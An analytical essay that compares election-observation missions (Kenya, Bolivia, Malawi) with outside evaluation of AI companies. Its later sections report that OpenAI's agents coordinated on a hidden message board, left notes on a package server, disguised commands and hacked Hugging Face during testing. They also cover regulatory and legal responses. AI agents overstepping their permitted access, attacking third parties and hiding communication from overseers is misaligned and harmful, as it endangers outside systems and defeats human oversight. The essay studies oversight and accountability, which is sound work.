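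The number of recommendations a government adopts can be misleading. A government could adopt ten out of eleven by retraining polling staff, reprinting manuals and making eight other minor changes, while keeping its allies in charge of the election commission.

### Why observers avoid the words "free and fair"

Journalists at a mission's press conference usually ask whether the election was free and fair. Many missions no longer answer in those words, because there is no agreed point at which an election stops being fair. A single verdict can't describe an election in which officials counted every vote honestly but state television ignored the opposition during the campaign. Either answer can also do harm, because "yes" lets the government dismiss every criticism in the report and "no" can bring people onto the streets before the mission has finished its work.

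ODIHR instead compares each part of the election with the country's own law and with the commitments that OSCE states made in Copenhagen in 1990, such as keeping votes secret and giving parties access to the media without discrimination. A government can act on these findings, but it can also quote the most favourable one, and readers of a carefully worded forty-page report may struggle to tell what the mission thought of the election overall.

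### Kenya, 2017

Kenyans voted on 8 August 2017. Two days later, before the electoral commission declared a winner, the main international missions issued largely favourable statements about the voting and the counting at polling stations. John Kerry, a former US secretary of state who co-led the Carter Center's mission, expressed confidence in the commission's procedures. On 11 August the commission announced that President Uhuru Kenyatta had won 54.3 per cent of the vote and Raila Odinga 44.7 per cent. ELOG's quick count estimated Kenyatta's share at 54.0 per cent.

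Odinga went to court, and on 1 September the Supreme Court annulled the election by four votes to two. The commission had declared the result before it had all the forms from polling stations, and it did not fully obey an order to let experts examine its computer servers. The majority held that the commission had broken the constitution's rules on sending and verifying results so seriously that the result was invalid regardless of the size of Kenyatta's lead.

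The quick count and the judgment are compatible. ELOG had strong evidence that the national total matched the figures officials announced at the stations. The court decided whether the commission had followed the law and could prove its result, and a sample of polling stations cannot show either. The missions had described their statements as preliminary, but many Kenyans took them as an endorsement. Kenyatta won the repeat election in October with 98 per cent of the vote after Odinga boycotted it.

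### Bolivia, 2019

In Bolivia, a presidential candidate with at least 40 per cent of the vote and a ten-point lead wins without a runoff. On the evening of 20 October 2019, the authorities stopped publishing the preliminary count with about 84 per cent of tally sheets processed and President Evo Morales 7.9 points ahead. When they resumed the next day, his lead had passed ten points. Observers from the Organization of American States (OAS) said that evening that the change was hard to explain. His final official lead was 10.6 points.

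If each tally sheet held the same number of votes, Morales's lead on the remaining 16 per cent would have been:

lead = (10.6 − 0.84 × 7.9) ÷ 0.16 = 24.8 points

The late sheets were not a random selection, which may explain the suspicious-looking jump from 8 points to 25. Many came from rural areas where Morales was popular. Late reports from remote stations distort quick counts in the same way.

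The OAS then audited the election at the government's request. On 10 November it published preliminary findings of serious manipulation, and Morales promised a new election. He resigned the same day, after the head of the armed forces suggested it, and went into exile. More than thirty people died in the unrest surrounding the dispute.

In *Do Shifts in Late-Counted Votes Signal Fraud?*, Nicolás Idrobo, Dorothy Kronick and Francisco Rodríguez found that region and whether voters lived in town or countryside explained most of the shift in late-counted votes. The sudden late surge that the OAS had presented as evidence of fraud came from errors in method and coding. The OAS replied that its audit also rested on other evidence, including altered tally sheets and an undeclared computer server. Critics disputed some of that evidence too, but the statistical errors do not settle whether anyone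 altered tally sheets. Morales's party won the next election, in October 2020, with 55 per cent of the vote, which shows that it had wide support but not that the 2019 count was honest.

### Malawi, 2019

Observers in Malawi were more cautious. After the vote on 21 May 2019, international missions praised the conduct of the voting, criticised parts of the campaign and did not judge the results, which officials were still adding up. On 27 May the electoral commission declared that President Peter Mutharika had won with 38.6 per cent, about three points ahead of Lazarus Chakwera. Result sheets then emerged with new figures written over correction fluid.

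Protests continued for months while Chakwera and another candidate, Saulos Chilima, challenged the result. In February 2020 the Constitutional Court found widespread and systematic irregularities and annulled the election. It also ruled that a president needs more than half of the votes. Chakwera won the repeat election that June with about 59 per cent of the vote. The pandemic kept nearly all international observers away from the repeat election.

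The missions' caution protected their reputations, because they had not endorsed a tally they hadn't seen, but they did little to expose the problem. The petitioners exposed it, using the commission's own result sheets and testimony from people who had been in the tally centres.

### Speed, scope and open data

In all three countries, observers spoke before officials had finished adding up the results. Waiting two months would have left the public with rumours and the candidates' own claims. Missions can instead list the stages they have assessed and those still under way, and announce when they will report on the rest. They need to take more care with an unexplained pattern in the figures, because people may act on a suspicion long before anyone can test it. The OAS could have asked for the late tally sheets and compared them with earlier results from the same places before drawing attention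 to the trend.

A good method can also distract from what it does not cover. Kenya's quick count was accurate, but supporters of the government cited it as though it had settled the separate question before the court. A mission should state such limits at the start of its press release, because few people read the methods section.

Open data would have helped in each case. If the OAS had published its data and code with its audit, other researchers could have found the errors in days instead of months. Kenya's commission did put its polling-station forms online in 2022. Observers had called for this, but the 2017 judgment probably had more influence than any of their recommendations.

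### When criticism leads to reform, protest or sanctions

In *Monitoring Democracy*, Kelley found that observers could improve elections, but that governments often ignored their advice. Reform was more likely when people inside the country wanted it and outsiders had something to offer or withhold, such as European Union membership.

Criticism can also lead to protest. Hyde and Nikolay Marinov, in *Information and Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2014), found that protests after an election were more likely when credible international observers had criticised it. People who suspect fraud may hesitate to protest alone, and a critical report shows them that others share their suspicion. The same mechanism can contribute to violence. Ursula Daxecker's study of African elections, *The Cost of Exposing Cheating* (2012), found more violence after fraudulent elections when international observers were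 present.

Sanctions depend on politics as well as evidence. In *Who Is Punished?* (2010), Daniela Donno found that regional organisations were more likely to act against a flawed election when monitors had documented the violations, and less likely when the country was strategically important to their members.

Some leaders invite election observers and cheat anyway, even though a critical report can hurt them. Hyde calls them "pseudo-democrats". In *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma*, Hyde argues that inviting observers began with governments that meant to hold honest elections and wanted to prove it. Foreign donors and investors rewarded them, and other governments copied them until refusing observers looked like an admission of cheating.

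A small invented example shows why the gamble can be rational. Suppose a favourable report is worth 10 to a cheating ruler, a critical one costs 10, and refusing observers costs 5. If p is the chance of a critical report, the ruler expects to gain:

10 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = 10 − 20p

Inviting observers is better for the ruler than refusing and losing 5 whenever p, the probability of a critical report, is below 0.75, so the ruler invites them even when p is 70 per cent. Without a penalty for refusing, the ruler would invite them only when p was below 0.5.

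Hyde does not discuss AI, but the example suggests that public pressure on companies to admit evaluators will also lead companies with poor safeguards to admit them. Those companies would have the strongest reason to limit what the evaluators see.

### Who can act on a finding about an AI company?

A developer's managers can act fastest, because they can stop a training run the same day, but they also bear the cost of stopping it. The board can overrule them, but only on matters it hears about. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee for such matters. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of reporting by Politico, California's approval of the company's restructuring in 2025 depended on a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security.

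Customers can leave, but the finding may not involve the product they use. OpenAI said the July break-in did not affect its customers' data or its services, so a business that uses ChatGPT to draft letters had little reason to switch. Legislators can ask questions in public, though one member of Congress alone can't compel an answer. Regulators and state attorneys general can demand documents, and courts can order a company to change its conduct.

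### What changed after METR's August report

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack gave the public its first outside account of how OpenAI's agents reasoned and cooperated, though OpenAI limited the dates and questions it could cover. Much of the response to the attack had begun before METR published its findings on 26 August 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Could METR's published report have caused it? |
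|---|---|---|
| 10 August | A congressman asks OpenAI for logs | No |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a training pause and new safeguards | No, though METR's private reports may have contributed |
| By 24 August | Fifteen state attorneys general demand that OpenAI preserve its records | No |
| 9 September | A senator asks why OpenAI limited the investigation | Yes; the letter cites the report |
| 30 September | California serves a subpoena on OpenAI | Possibly, as one source among several |
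| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Possibly, as one source among several |

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the new controls would add about 20 per cent to the computing needed for some parts of training. OpenAI told reporters that the controls were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack, although the attack had made them more urgent. Eight days later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed the company's stronger safeguards to the incident and, separately, to the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model, but neither explanation mentioned METR.

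METR may still have had some influence in private. It sent OpenAI two draft reports before mid-August, and its published account drew attention to the agents whose tasks were impossible. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, about 22 per cent, but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The company now trains models to report a broken task or stop safely. Only OpenAI could say how much METR influenced its conclusion or the change in training.

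The report had a clearer effect on the debate over outside scrutiny. In a letter to OpenAI, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited the report, asked whether the company had refused METR any information, and used the case to argue for mandatory independent audits. The letter also described evidence outside the investigation's scope. Other researchers, without special access, had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. METR's report did not describe this channel.

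Requests for raw data were less successful. Casar (2026), the congressman who had written on 10 August, complained on 2 September that OpenAI's reply was insufficient because it did not include the logs. The attorneys general wrote before METR published, and they asked for more than information. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they wanted OpenAI to protect employees who reported wrongdoing and to stop the tests that led to the attack until it could show they were safe.

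### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta argues in the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, and says OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations.

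METR and California both put the number of attacking agents at about 700, but the state could have obtained the figure from OpenAI. The state's main allegations concern safeguards, missed warnings and public promises, which METR had no mandate to examine. Bonta's office had also been following the incident from the start, so California would probably have investigated without METR's report.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that best shows the value of legal powers. The state says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has tested the claim, and the two counts may use different definitions. If the claim is right and the counts are comparable, AI watchdogs and others who relied on public disclosures did not know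 about at least 53 incidents.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that California's suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He listed the publication of independent reports among the company's efforts since the hack. METR's work therefore supports OpenAI's defence that it has been open, although it also documents misconduct by OpenAI's agents.

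The size of the fines would depend on how the court counted violations. California can ask for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business. The total would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, but $5 billion if it counted one violation for each of a million people who saw a misleading safety claim. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than a fine of either size.

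Mills (2026) reported in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* that OpenAI announced its agreements with four outside evaluators on the day of the suit. Such contracts take time to negotiate, so the lawsuit probably did not lead to them, though it may have affected when OpenAI announced them.

### Quarterly reports and escalation

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that evaluators should assess a whole company periodically instead of testing one model when it goes on sale. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to report publicly at least every three months. They also discuss a weaker arrangement, in which a developer could block publication of the findings but would have to let the evaluator disclose the review's dates and purpose. This would improve on the terms of METR's Frontier Risk Report, which let a company withdraw without the public knowing it had taken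 part.

Quarterly reports can be too slow for AI agents. The first message on the agents' board at OpenAI dates from 12 May, and the company discovered the attack 68 days later. A quarterly report published on 11 May would have missed the episode, and the next would have come out weeks after it was over. Charnock and colleagues therefore also want serious incidents to trigger separate investigations. METR had called in July for companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and for outsiders to investigate the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

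Escalation means taking a concern to someone with more authority when the first response is inadequate. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators first report to a named senior employee responsible for safety. If the problem was serious or remained unresolved, evaluators would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In exceptional cases, such as an imminent danger or a likely breach of the law, they would go to the government.

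Each step can fail. The senior employee may want to play down bad news, the board may lack independence or information, and companies may refuse to host evaluators voluntarily if the evaluators can report them to the state. Charnock and colleagues also don't specify what should trigger each step. Time limits could serve as triggers. OpenAI already expects its staff to pause an activity that sets off one of its most severe internal alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An evaluator's contract could require, for example, that any serious weakness the company has not fixed within 30 days be reported to the board.

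A clear way to escalate concerns to leadership might have helped OpenAI, because the leaders who handled the server failure in early July did not understand the significance of what an internal team had noticed in late May. Outside evaluators could have escalated the team's observation only if they had known about it.

### What the law requires companies to report

SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York require the largest frontier AI developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state.

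| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Developers covered by SB 53 must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the models they use internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Charnock and colleagues chose the same interval for evaluators' reports. The state would then receive the company's view of its risks, and the public would receive an outsider's view covering roughly the same period.

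The definition of an incident matters more than the deadlines. SB 53 covers certain events that cause death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July attack arguably qualifies, because OpenAI's agents disguised some of their commands and ExploitGym tested hacking, not deception. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly within two days of discovery, faster than either law requires.

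The earlier warnings were more important. If the activity that OpenAI's staff noticed on 26 May had counted as a critical safety incident, SB 53 would have required a report by 10 June, a month before the agents broke into Hugging Face. New York's RAISE Act, had it been in force, would have required one by 29 May. But the agents injured nobody by leaving notes for one another on a package server, and a lawyer could reasonably have advised that this activity was not reportable.

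Watchdogs will not see most of these reports. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an annual summary with the companies' names removed. Confidentiality may encourage companies to report more fully, and some details could help an attacker if published. But outsiders will still have to wait for a lawsuit to compare a company's public list of incidents with what it told the state.
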